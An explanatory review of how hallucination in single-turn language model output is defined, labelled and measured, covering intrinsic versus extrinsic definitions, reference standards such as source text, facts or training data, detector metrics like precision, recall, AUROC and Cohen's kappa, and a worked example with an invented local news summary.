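# Measuring and detecting hallucination in single-turn text generation

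## What hallucination is and what measuring it involves

A language model hallucinates when it states something that its source, its training data or the known facts do not support. For example, a summary might put a meeting in the wrong month, or a biography might credit a real chemist with a prize she never won. Measuring hallucination requires deciding which statements count as hallucinations, then finding and counting them in the model's output. Researchers still disagree about which statements count, so two teams can report very different rates for the same output.

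### How a language model produces text

A language model is a large neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next word a probability. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write, a program picks one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Once "all" has been added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the network produces a marker that ends the response. Models actually work with tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks something other than the most likely token, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

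Nothing in this loop checks whether a sentence is true. Its answers are often correct because the training text contains many questions followed by correct answers. After the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, for example, "Charles" is a very likely next word, and then "Darwin". When the training text contains little about a subject, the loop still produces a plausible next word. Developers train the model further on instructions, and on pairs of replies in which people marked the one they preferred. That helps, though the preferred replies are not always true. In one sample that Jurafsky and Martin reprint, the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, and the preferred reply falsely states that Americans call every processed food in a bottle a smoothie.

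Single-turn generation means one prompt and one response. The prompt can include more than the user typed, since chat products generally put standing instructions (a system prompt) before the user's text. *Text Generation* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), a review of 257 papers, treats dialogue as a multi-turn task in which each reply has to fit the exchange so far. In dialogue, a mistake in one reply can become a premise of a later one.

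How hallucination is measured depends heavily on whether the prompt contains a document. In summarisation, the prompt contains one or more source texts, which the model shortens, usually to less than half their length. Extractive systems copy passages from the source, while abstractive systems write new sentences and, according to Becker and colleagues, often hallucinate. A checker can compare the summary with the source. In open-ended generation, the model works only from a question or an instruction, such as a request for a biography of Marie Curie, so the checker must first find evidence and decide which of it to trust.

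### Where the word came from

The term "hallucination" began in psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without an external stimulus. Computer vision researchers first used it in a fairly positive sense, for invented detail that they wanted. In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) described an algorithm that enlarged tiny faces in surveillance footage to between 16 and 64 times as many pixels, and remarked that the extra pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated". In a 2015 blog post, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy used the verb for text. A small network he had trained on Wikipedia produced a Yahoo web address that did not exist, and he wrote that the model "just hallucinated it".

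The word soon came to mean a fault. In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) point to work from 2017 on translation systems whose output was fluent but unrelated to the input. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave what they called the standard definition, content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They defended the term by comparing such text to a human hallucination, which feels real to the person who has it. Hallucinated text similarly reads as though it were based on something real.

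Psychiatric researchers cited by Maleki and colleagues object to the analogy because a model has no senses to deceive, and because it associates people with schizophrenia with a machine's faults. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a philosophical objection that a model is indifferent to truth and so cannot misperceive it. Alternative terms include "confabulation" and "fabrication". Maleki and colleagues also searched fourteen databases, collected 333 records that defined "hallucination", and found no consistent usage among them.

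### Why fluent text hides errors

In 2015, a reader could hardly miss that generated text was unreliable. The network that produced the false Yahoo address also wrote of "the majority of Arab countries' capitalide". Current models write clean prose whether or not the content is right. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) points out that nearly every output now sounds plausible, so plausibility no longer separates good outputs from bad, and that an error in a confident tone gives the reader no cue to check it.

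Readers' own reports are of limited help in measuring hallucination because people can describe only the errors they noticed. In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, and 58% of those named poor content quality as the main sign. Another 14% of participants did not know whether they had encountered any.

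Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, recorded the brain activity of 27 people while each judged 120 sentences. Participants looked at a picture for six seconds, read a model-written description of it one word at a time, and then answered whether the two matched. They were right 84% of the time overall and 86% to 91% of the time on sentences with an error, depending on the type of error, so they must also have rejected a fair number of correct sentences. The brain's response within the first 300 milliseconds was stronger when someone caught a wrong word than when they missed one. That fits with people failing to register the error, rather than noticing it and letting it go.

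These were short image descriptions, and the participants knew to look for mistakes and had the picture fresh in mind. Someone skimming a summary of a report they have not read has neither advantage, so 84% probably overstates how well people detect mistakes in everyday reading. Detection is also difficult for language models. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces a test set of more than 42,000 labelled examples, describes detection by these models as an unsolved problem.

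### A worked example

Suppose a local paper carries this item:

> Harwick council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to close the Mill Road bridge. Repairs will begin in March.

And suppose a model, asked for a summary, produces this:

> Harwick council voted at Mill Road to close the bridge, built in 1931. Repairs begin in May. Residents opposed the closure.

The town, article and summary are all invented. The summary makes five claims, where a claim is a single statement that a reader can check on its own.

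| Claim | What the article shows | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the bridge | Supports it | True |
| Repairs begin in May | Contradicts it (March) | False |
| The vote was held at Mill Road | Neither confirms nor contradicts it; the summary recombines the article's own words | Not established |
| The bridge was built in 1931 | Nothing on the subject | True |
| Residents opposed the closure | Nothing on the subject | False |

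Anyone who measures how much of a summary is hallucination makes four choices that affect the answer, whether or not they mention them.

One is what the text must agree with. Jurafsky and Martin define hallucinating as generating text that is factually incorrect, so the 1931 claim is not a hallucination by their definition. Ji and colleagues define the term relative to the source, so by theirs it is, because the article doesn't mention 1931. Researchers call agreement with the source document faithfulness and agreement with established facts factuality. Those who check a summary against its source may also separate claims that contradict the source (intrinsic hallucination) from claims that it neither supports nor contradicts (extrinsic hallucination). Four of the five claims lack support in the article, but only one contradicts it.

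The hallucination rate also depends on the unit counted. Four of the summary's five claims are unsupported, so the rate is 80% by claim. It is 100% by sentence, because each of the three sentences contains at least one unsupported claim, even the one that also contains the supported claim about the council's vote. If the unit is the whole summary, it counts as one hallucinated summary, and it would count the same with one unsupported claim instead of four.

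Measuring hallucination also requires someone or something to judge the output. Human judgment is the usual reference point, but it is slow and expensive. The cheapest substitute is string matching, which marks an answer correct if it contains the expected words. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) found that this rule agreed with a human annotator in more than 95% of English cases and more than 88% of cases in other languages. The errors typically came when the expected answer already appeared in the question. For example, if the question is whether the Nile or the Amazon is longer and the expected answer is "the Nile", a model could reply that the Amazon is longer than the Nile and be marked correct. For free text, evaluators now often use a judge model, a language model prompted to grade another model's output. Jurafsky and Martin note that evaluators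 often compare such a judge with human experts on a small sample. A judge model is one kind of detector, which is any automatic method that flags or scores output as hallucinated.

The last choice is the denominator. Two of the five Harwick claims are false when checked against the facts, which gives a rate of 40%. If the evaluator excludes the claim about where the vote took place, because nobody can establish it, the rate is two out of four, or 50%. Refusals make a bigger difference. Suppose a model is asked ten questions, answers three correctly and three wrongly, and replies "I don't know" to the other four. Its hallucination rate is 30% of all questions, 50% of the questions it answered, or 70% of all questions if the graders also count refusals as failures.

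Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They then surveyed 24 first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

### The statistics

Most methods for checking one text against another are based on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The council voted 7 to 2" entails that nine councillors voted for or against, and it contradicts the claim that the vote was unanimous. It neither entails nor contradicts the claim that the council has nine members, since some members may have been absent. This third relation is usually called neutral. Programs that test entailment commonly give each of the three relations a probability. For the article and the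 claim that repairs begin in May, a good program might return 0.02 for entailment, 0.05 for neutral and 0.93 for contradiction.

Precision and recall describe how well a detector's flags match a set of trusted labels. For example, human readers might mark 20 of 100 claims as unsupported, and a detector might flag 25 claims, including 15 of those 20. Precision is the share of the detector's flags that are right, 15/25 or 0.60. Recall is the share of the unsupported claims that it found, 15/20 or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low. Using the formula in Hockenmaier's *CS447 Natural Language Processing*, F1 here is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67.

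Plain accuracy can badly mislead, though it looks simpler. This detector is right about 85 of the 100 claims (the 15 it caught and the 70 sound ones it left alone), but a detector that never flags anything would be right about 80. Lecture slides from Wellesley College give a more extreme example, in which a program for finding passages about smell in literature scores 99.99% but is useless because it labels every paragraph "not about smell".

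Many detectors give each claim a score instead of a yes or no, so their precision and recall depend on the cut-off the user chooses. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated claim scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. Suppose two hallucinated claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound claims score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first hallucinated claim scores higher than all three sound claims, and the second scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are therefore ranked correctly, which gives an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scoring gives about 0.5.

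A detector with a high AUROC can still be of little use, because AUROC does not reflect how rare hallucinations are. The detector with 0.60 precision wrongly flagged 10 of 80 sound claims, or one in eight. On 1,020 claims that include the same 20 hallucinations, it would still catch about 15 but would also raise about 125 false alarms. Its precision would drop to 0.11, even though its ability to rank claims had not changed.

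All of these figures treat the human labels as correct, but annotators disagree, and annotator agreement measures how much. The raw percentage of matching labels overstates how reliable the labels are, because two people who mark most claims as supported will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of 100 claims as unsupported, and 15 of those are the same claims. They agree on 90 claims. The agreement expected by chance is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.68, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), about 0.69. If each instead marks only six claims, with one in common, they still agree on 90 claims, but kappa falls to 0.11 because they would agree more often by chance.

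## Telling intrinsic from extrinsic hallucination

Two definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination are in common use, one from 2020 and one from 2022. They sound alike, but some errors are intrinsic under one and extrinsic under the other.

### Two definitions

The 2020 definition comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues), for which annotators marked the unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article did not count as hallucinations. The paper sorts hallucinations "by the information source". It describes intrinsic hallucinations as resulting from "synthesizing content using the information present in the input document", and extrinsic ones as "model generations that ignore the source material altogether".

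Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations differ in where the wrong material came from. One of the articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. It named Sadiq Khan as his likely Labour rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". That error is intrinsic, because Khan, London and the office of mayor are all in the article and the system combined them wrongly. Another system wrote about a "Nigel Goldsmith". The name "Nigel" is extrinsic because it doesn't appear in the article.

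In their 2022 survey, Ji and colleagues classify hallucinations by their logical relation to the source. Intrinsic hallucination is output "that contradicts the source content", and extrinsic hallucination is output that the source can neither support nor contradict. These are the contradiction and neutral relations from entailment testing. In their intrinsic example, the summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, but the source dates it to 2019. Their extrinsic example is a statement that China has begun COVID-19 vaccine trials, when the source mentions trials but not China.

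Ji and colleagues write that they adopt the definition of Maynez and colleagues. But 2021 appears nowhere in the Ebola source, so the wrong date is extrinsic when classified by origin. In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) called a very similar error extrinsic because the wrong year was absent from the source. The source dated Ban Ki-moon's re-election as UN Secretary-General to June 2011, and the summary gave 2007.

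The London examples also switch labels under the 2022 definition. "Former London mayor" becomes extrinsic because the article doesn't rule out that Khan had been mayor before Johnson. "Nigel" becomes intrinsic because it conflicts with the candidate's name in the article.

The meaning of the distinction had already changed before Ji and colleagues wrote. In *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) described the two types as facts "contradicted" by the source and facts "neutral" to it, and attributed them to Maynez and colleagues. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) credits Ji and colleagues with making the distinction standard. The definition based on contradiction is now the more common one.

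Here are the five claims from the Harwick summary under both definitions.

| Claim | 2020 definition (origin of the material) | 2022 definition (relation to the article) |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the bridge | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| Repairs begin in May | Extrinsic: "May" is not in the article | Intrinsic: the article gives March |
| The vote was held at Mill Road | Intrinsic: it recombines the article's own words | Extrinsic: the article gives no venue |
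| The bridge was built in 1931 | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Residents opposed the closure | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |

Both columns contain one intrinsic and three extrinsic hallucinations, but they disagree about two of the claims. Two teams could therefore publish identical counts for this summary while classifying its claims differently. The May claim is also arguable under the 2020 definition. Someone who marks only the word "May" will call it extrinsic, but someone who marks the whole sentence could say that it distorts what the article said about repairs, which sounds more like an intrinsic error.

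*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that differences in results across benchmarks partly reflect differences in how the benchmarks define hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reports that the share of papers that define the term has fallen steadily since 2021, so readers often have to infer the definition from a paper's examples.

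### What each definition is good for

Sorting hallucinations by origin helps in finding their cause. Maynez and colleagues suspected that a model tends to make intrinsic errors when it processes the document poorly, and extrinsic errors when it makes little use of the document and writes as it would in open-ended generation.

Telling the two types apart can also guide repairs. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that replaced names and numbers missing from the source with ones of the same kind that the source contained. In 95 of the summaries it changed, the share with extrinsic hallucinations fell from 72% to 9%, and the share of faithful summaries rose from 24% to 60%. But the share with intrinsic hallucinations rose from 2% to 29%, because the program sometimes picked the wrong replacement. In one summary, it changed Helmut Kohl's age at death from 87, which was extrinsic but true, to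 39, which was intrinsic and false.

Sorting hallucinations by whether they contradict the input is more useful for checking, because it shows what evidence the checker needs. If a document places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the summary places it in Rome, the checker can find the error using the document alone. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this example and notes that checking claims that go beyond the input often requires outside knowledge.

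### True information that the source does not contain

Maynez and colleagues call information a factual hallucination if it is correct but missing from the document. For example, the London article never gave the year of the election, but the journalist's summary and one system's summary both correctly included "2016". The claim that the Harwick bridge was built in 1931 is another example.

Factual hallucinations are usually extrinsic, but some are intrinsic. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting them. If a journalist writes "President Obama", the phrase is true, but it is intrinsic under the 2020 definition because it combines the article's material in a way the article does not support. Under the 2022 definition, a true statement is intrinsic if the source states the fact incorrectly. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025)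 gives the example of a response that correctly dates Google's founding to 1998 when the supplied text says 2001.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a summary may contain information that is not in the source article. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus in 2020 and argued for allowing it. They pointed out that people who write summaries in their own words naturally draw on what they know, and that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. They considered hallucinations "acceptable if they lead to better summaries", provided that the summary is true given both the article and general background knowledge.

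The case against allowing extrinsic additions is mostly about risk. Ji and colleagues accept that a true addition can make a summary more informative, but they note that most of the literature treats extrinsic material with caution because it can't be verified from the source. A reader who has only the article cannot tell a true addition from a false one. In the systems that Maynez and colleagues tested, over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

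Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that hallucinated content was correct much more often. They labelled all 2,838 entities (names, places, dates and numbers) in 800 summaries of BBC articles written by BART, then one of the best summarisation models. One summary changed its article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name were both correct, but neither appeared in the article.

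| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not hallucinated | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Hallucinated and true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Hallucinated and not true | 421 | 14.8% |
| Intrinsic (2020 sense) | 55 | 1.9% |

Cao and colleagues concluded that more than half of the hallucinated entities were factual. The share is 51% (441 of 862) without the 55 intrinsic ones, which the experiments left out, and 48% with them. But the labellers counted an entity as non-factual when a web search neither proved nor disproved it, so some of the 421 extrinsic entities labelled non-factual may have been true.

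This does not really conflict with the 90% figure. Maynez and colleagues judged each summary as a whole, so one false detail made it non-factual. The system that correctly added "2016" also invented a Conservative MP called "Zac Goldwin", so its summary counted as non-factual despite the correct year. Cao and colleagues would have counted the year and the name separately. They also tested a newer model and looked only at entities, so a summary with the right names but the wrong events could still score well.

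They traced many of the true additions to BART's training on other BBC articles, whose summaries often include background missing from the articles themselves. A model trained on different summaries might add less, or be wrong more often.

### Separating true additions from false ones

Cao and colleagues also tried to sort the entities automatically, using two probabilities for each. The prior, P(e | c), is the probability a language model assigns to entity e given only the rest of the summary, c. The posterior, P(e | c, S), comes from a second model that is also given the source document, S. They assumed that adding the source would do little to raise the probability of a false entity. Their classifier compared entities on these two probabilities and on whether the entity appeared in the source, then labelled each one according to the 20 most similar examples that people had labelled.

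The probabilities hardly helped in deciding whether an entity was hallucinated. The classifier was right 93.1% of the time, compared with 92.9% for simply checking whether the entity appeared in the source. The probabilities helped much more in deciding whether an entity was true, raising accuracy from 81.3% to 91.0%. But when the classifier had to sort entities into non-hallucinated, true and false, it found only 56% of the false ones.

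Judge models have struggled with the same task. In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) inserted descriptions of people and places into correct news summaries. Some descriptions were true (Belfast as a city of the United Kingdom) and some were false (Belfast as a city in America). Judges had to classify 1,336 summaries as correct, factual hallucination or non-factual hallucination. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. Letting it retrieve evidence raised its F1 only to 0.50.

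True additions caused most of the difficulty, and Qi and colleagues attribute this to bias from the judge's own knowledge. A judge that has learned where Belfast is may not flag that the article never gave its location. Current judges may well do better, but a test set with only false additions would not reveal this weakness.

### When a true addition should count

Deciding which hallucinations to count can change how models rank. For *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), experts labelled hallucinations in summaries by ten models, with a separate "benign" category for those that the passage does not support but a reader would accept or welcome. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate. With benign and disputed cases included, its rate rose to 84% and it tied for seventh-lowest. These rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose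 summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.

They use "extrinsic" in a third way, for material that is both unsupported and nonfactual. Under their labels, the 1931 claim is benign rather than extrinsic.

The most recent evidence suggests that the answer should depend on what the writer was asked to do. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. It broke each summary into claims and measured the share supported by the evidence. When the source document was the only evidence allowed, human summaries scored about 0.06 above the models' average on four datasets. On the fifth, which pairs research papers with summaries for a general audience, the humans scored 0.689 and the models averaged 0.741.

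The people who wrote those lay summaries had explained the science using background that was not in the paper. The human score recovered once Liu and colleagues also allowed evidence from the web. Their prompts for the other four datasets forbade outside information, while the prompt for the science papers invited accessible explanations of technical terms.

Evaluators can settle much of the old dispute over whether true additions count as errors by following the prompt. If the prompt forbids outside information, a true addition is still an error. If it invites explanation, an addition should count as an error only if it is false. Many prompts do neither, in which case it is sensible to report two error rates, one that counts true additions and one that doesn't.

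### The same distinction in other tasks

Ji and colleagues apply the two types well beyond summarisation. The examples below are theirs.

| Task | Source | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The conversation so far, plus any supplied facts | A hotel listed as moderately priced becomes expensive | The reply adds that the hotel is in San Diego |
| Question answering | Documents found for the question | The Dow Jones average covers 30 stock indexes (the source has 30 companies) | "Sadducee" means a deceitful person, which the documents cannot verify |
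| Data-to-text | A table or database record | A basketball team with 18 wins and 5 losses is given as 18-4 | The team has won six of its last seven games |
| Translation | The sentence in the original language | "Mike goes to the bookstore" becomes "Jerry doesn't go" | Mike goes "happily" and "with his friend" |

Tolerance for additions varies with the task. Ji and colleagues describe it as very low in summarisation and data-to-text generation, where a wrong entry in a description of patient records could do harm. It is higher in dialogue, because a chatbot that only repeated its input would be dull. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) takes a stricter approach in using the 2022 definition to label summaries, dialogue and data-to-text output. In its example, the source text is about a man buying a Nubian goat, and the added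 statement that the Nubian is a British breed counts as extrinsic even though it is true.

Question answering fits this distinction less well, and Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of hallucination for it. A system may retrieve several documents that disagree, so one can support a claim that another contradicts. If the system retrieves nothing, there is no source document to check the answer against. In one attempt to fill that gap, *HalluLens* (2025) redefines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data.

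Translation researchers often use "hallucination" more narrowly, for output unrelated to the source text. Ji and colleagues reprint an example in which a German sentence about stricter controls was translated as a claim that blood alone moves the wheel of history. Under this definition, translating "Mike" as "Jerry" is probably a mistranslation rather than a hallucination.

### Sorting a doubtful claim

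The labelling steps that Cao and colleagues used for entities also work for whole claims, with a few additions.

1. Rewrite the claim so that it makes sense alone, and decide exactly what counts as the source.
2. Check whether the source supports the claim, directly or by inference. Chen and colleagues had an article that never used the word "three" but from which a reader could infer that police had arrested three fugitives. "Three" was therefore faithful, though their program changed it to "two".
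3. If the source does not support the claim, ask whether both could be true. If they could not, the claim is intrinsic under the 2022 definition. If they could, it is extrinsic.
4. Note whether the wrong material appears somewhere in the source. This gives the 2020 label, which helps when comparing results with older work.
5. Look for outside evidence and record the claim as true, false or not established. Keeping "not established" separate avoids counting every obscure detail as false.
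6. Check whether the prompt allowed outside information before deciding if a true addition counts as an error.

Step 3 is the hardest, as an example from Huang and colleagues shows. The source article reports an earthquake "north of the city of Lucca", and the summary places it in central Italy. Both statements could be true, because Lucca is in Tuscany, which is usually considered part of central Italy, and a place north of Lucca can still be in Tuscany. The claim is therefore extrinsic under the 2022 definition, although Huang and colleagues treat "central" as contradicting "north". Under the 2020 definition it is arguably intrinsic, because the article contains the word "central" in a sentence about an earlier earthquake in Abruzzo.

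A labeller who didn't know where Lucca is could easily have agreed with Huang and colleagues. Labelling instructions therefore need to specify how much general knowledge labellers may use when deciding whether two statements conflict.

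## Choosing what the text must be true to

The 2020 and 2022 definitions both compare a model's output with a source document, but open-ended generation doesn't have one. Suppose someone asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and supplies no document. The answer "Jon Fosse" is right and "Haruki Murakami" is wrong, but nothing in the prompt supports or contradicts either. Read literally, the 2022 definition makes both extrinsic hallucinations. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to compare them with something outside the prompt, and researchers disagree about what that should be.

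### A reference, a view and a rule for conflicts

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, the source of the Nobel example, breaks the problem into three choices. The first is the reference world, which is whatever counts as true, such as a document, a database or the facts. The second is the view, which is the part of that world available to the model when it answers. The third is a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict.

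For example, a prompt might state that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then ask where he lives. If the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, a summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt. Someone who tests factual question answering might accept the reply because it is true.

Once the evaluator has made these choices, each claim c in an output y for a prompt x has a value T(x, c) of true, false or unknown. In simplified notation, y is hallucinated if its claims, C(y), include at least one c for which T(x, c) = false. Unknown claims do not count as hallucinations.

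With the article as the reference, one of the five Harwick claims is false (the May date) and three are unknown. The paper's summarisation example adds the assumption that the article is a complete account of events. An evaluator could then mark any claim missing from the article as false, for a total of four. Without that assumption, the "unified" definition leaves out extrinsic hallucinations in the 2022 sense, so it does not fully cover the older definitions it is meant to unify.

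### Facts, instructions and the model's own words

Two surveys that first appeared in 2023 extended the definition to open-ended answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide hallucinations into errors of factuality and errors of faithfulness. (This Huang is not the lead author of the 2021 paper on summaries.)

Their factuality errors either contradict the facts or cannot be verified. A response that credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone contradicts the facts. One that blames the construction of the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of the "Parisian tiger" is a fabrication, since there is no evidence that such an animal existed. Their factuality errors also include overclaims, such as the claim that the tower is widely credited with starting the green architecture movement.

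"A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models" uses "faithfulness" to cover agreement with a source document, agreement with the user's instructions, and the consistency of the response with itself. In one of its examples, the user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies, in English, that the capital is Paris. In another, the model solves an equation step by step, correctly reaches 2x = 8, and concludes that x = 3.

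In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) divide hallucinations into three categories. Input-conflicting hallucinations deviate from what the user supplied, as when a summary changes a friend's name from Hill to Lucas. Context-conflicting hallucinations contradict something the model wrote earlier, as when an answer about the NBA commissioner starts with Adam Silver and ends by discussing his predecessor, Stern. Fact-conflicting hallucinations contradict established knowledge or cannot be verified against it, such as a wrong name for the mother of Afonso II of Portugal.

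The two schemes cover much the same errors under different names.

| What is wrong with the output | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the instruction | Faithfulness: instruction inconsistency | Input-conflicting |
| It departs from the supplied text | Faithfulness: context inconsistency | Input-conflicting |
| It contradicts itself | Faithfulness: logical inconsistency | Context-conflicting |
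| It contradicts the facts | Factuality: factual contradiction | Fact-conflicting |
| Nobody can verify it | Factuality: factual fabrication | Fact-conflicting |

Huang and colleagues use "context" to mean the text the user supplied, while Zhang and colleagues use it to mean what the model has already written. A "context hallucination rate" could therefore measure either of two unrelated problems.

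Counting ignored instructions as hallucination is also questionable. A model that ignores an instruction and writes "The capital of France is Paris" has made a true statement and invented nothing. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* treats a failure to follow instructions as a separate kind of error. That seems right for measurement, because otherwise a hallucination score would not distinguish a model that is careless about instructions from one that makes things up.

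The error rate depends on how we treat unverifiable claims. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many people would not call an idea for a research paper a hallucination just because nobody can verify it, but they count all unverifiable content as hallucination to keep the rule clear. Under their rule, the claim about where the Harwick vote took place counts as an error along with the two false claims, which raises the factual error rate from 40% to 60%.

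### Training data as the standard

*HalluLens*, whose authors include Ji and two co-authors from the 2022 survey, objects to both schemes because they treat factual errors as hallucinations. It instead judges a model only against what the model had access to. It defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that is "not consistent with the training data", and an intrinsic hallucination as output that is not consistent with the input.

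In their main example, a user asks a model whose training data ends in September 2023 when the latest Summer Olympics were. The model answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. By December 2024, the date the team uses for the facts, the right answer was Paris. The Tokyo answer is false, but the team does not count it as a hallucination because it matches the training data. If the model had said Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, the answer would have been an extrinsic hallucination.

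In another version, the prompt contains a document that states that the 2024 Games took place on Mars. The user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. This answer is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

The table adds the team's example of a made-up bookshop and compares the team's labels with those implied by Huang and colleagues' scheme.

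| Answer | True? | Judged against training data and input | Judged against facts and input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest Games were in Tokyo | No | Not a hallucination | Factuality hallucination |
| The latest Games were in Cape Town | No | Extrinsic | Factuality hallucination |
| Paris, when the document says Mars | Yes | Intrinsic | Faithfulness hallucination |
| Storyhouse, a bookshop that does not exist, is known for its novels | No | Extrinsic | Factuality hallucination |

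The choice of definition changes whether the answer counts as a hallucination only in the first row, but that row represents a large class of errors. Huang and colleagues count outdated answers as hallucinations, along with common misconceptions that a model has picked up from its training data, such as the belief that Edison invented the light bulb. Under the *HalluLens* definition, neither kind is a hallucination.

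One argument for judging text against the model's training data is that different errors need different fixes. A model that had learned to decline when it lacked information would have avoided the error about the bookshop. It might well still have said Tokyo, because nothing in its training data cast doubt on that answer, and it would need newer information to get the question right. A careful answer would at least have said how old the model's information was. The team also argues that the facts can be hard to establish and are sometimes controversial, while a standard based on training data does not depend on an outside authority.

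But the training-data standard is very lenient. Under the *HalluLens* definition, a claim is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Zhang and colleagues point out that training data contains trillions of tokens from the web, including a good deal of fabricated, outdated and biased material. A model that repeats a conspiracy theory from an obscure forum in its training data would not be hallucinating, even though it would mislead anyone who believed the answer.

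It is also hard to apply. Outsiders usually cannot inspect a model's training data, so the *HalluLens* tests use Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. *HalluLens* avoids web searches when checking long answers, since a search could return facts newer than the model.

Wikipedia is a much narrower standard than the one in the definition. If a model learned something true from a newspaper archive and Wikipedia doesn't mention it, the checker will find no support and count the claim against the model. The Tokyo answer would pass only if the checker used a copy of Wikipedia from before the Paris Games. In practice, these tests measure agreement with Wikipedia, which is close to the factuality testing the team wanted to avoid. Their questions about invented names, like Storyhouse, mostly avoid this problem because training data should contain no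 facts about something that doesn't exist.

The team presents its categories as aligned with the 2022 survey, but it counts content as intrinsic if the input either contradicts it or does not support it. The survey classed unsupported additions as extrinsic. All four unsupported claims in the Harwick summary are intrinsic under the team's definition, while only one is under the survey's.

Both of the 2023 surveys fail to separate claims that contradict a text from claims that the text merely doesn't support. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. The model answered Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mentioned. The answer was unsupported but didn't contradict the paragraphs, yet Zhang and colleagues call it input-conflicting. Huang and colleagues likewise call it context inconsistency when a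 model assumes that a nurse is a woman and the text hasn't said so. A rate based on any of these three schemes therefore can't show how often a model contradicts a document rather than adding to it.

### Whether a hallucination has to be confident

These standards concern what a claim is compared with. Another dispute is about how the model presents the claim. Suppose a model answers the Nobel question with "I'm not sure, but it may have been Haruki Murakami." The name is wrong, but the reader can tell that the answer is uncertain.

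Kim and colleagues propose not counting this as a hallucination. They define a hallucination as an incorrect response that is "confident", meaning that it does not explicitly express uncertainty. They count both abstentions and hedged answers as expressing uncertainty.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, consider incentives and reach a similar definition, in which only confident errors count as hallucinations. If every error counted, an uncertain model could avoid hallucinating only by abstaining, which would withhold a lot of correct information. Under their definition, it can give its best guess and indicate its confidence. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* adds that most classifications ignore differences in harm, giving the same label to a hedged error that the user discounts and a confident one that the user acts on.

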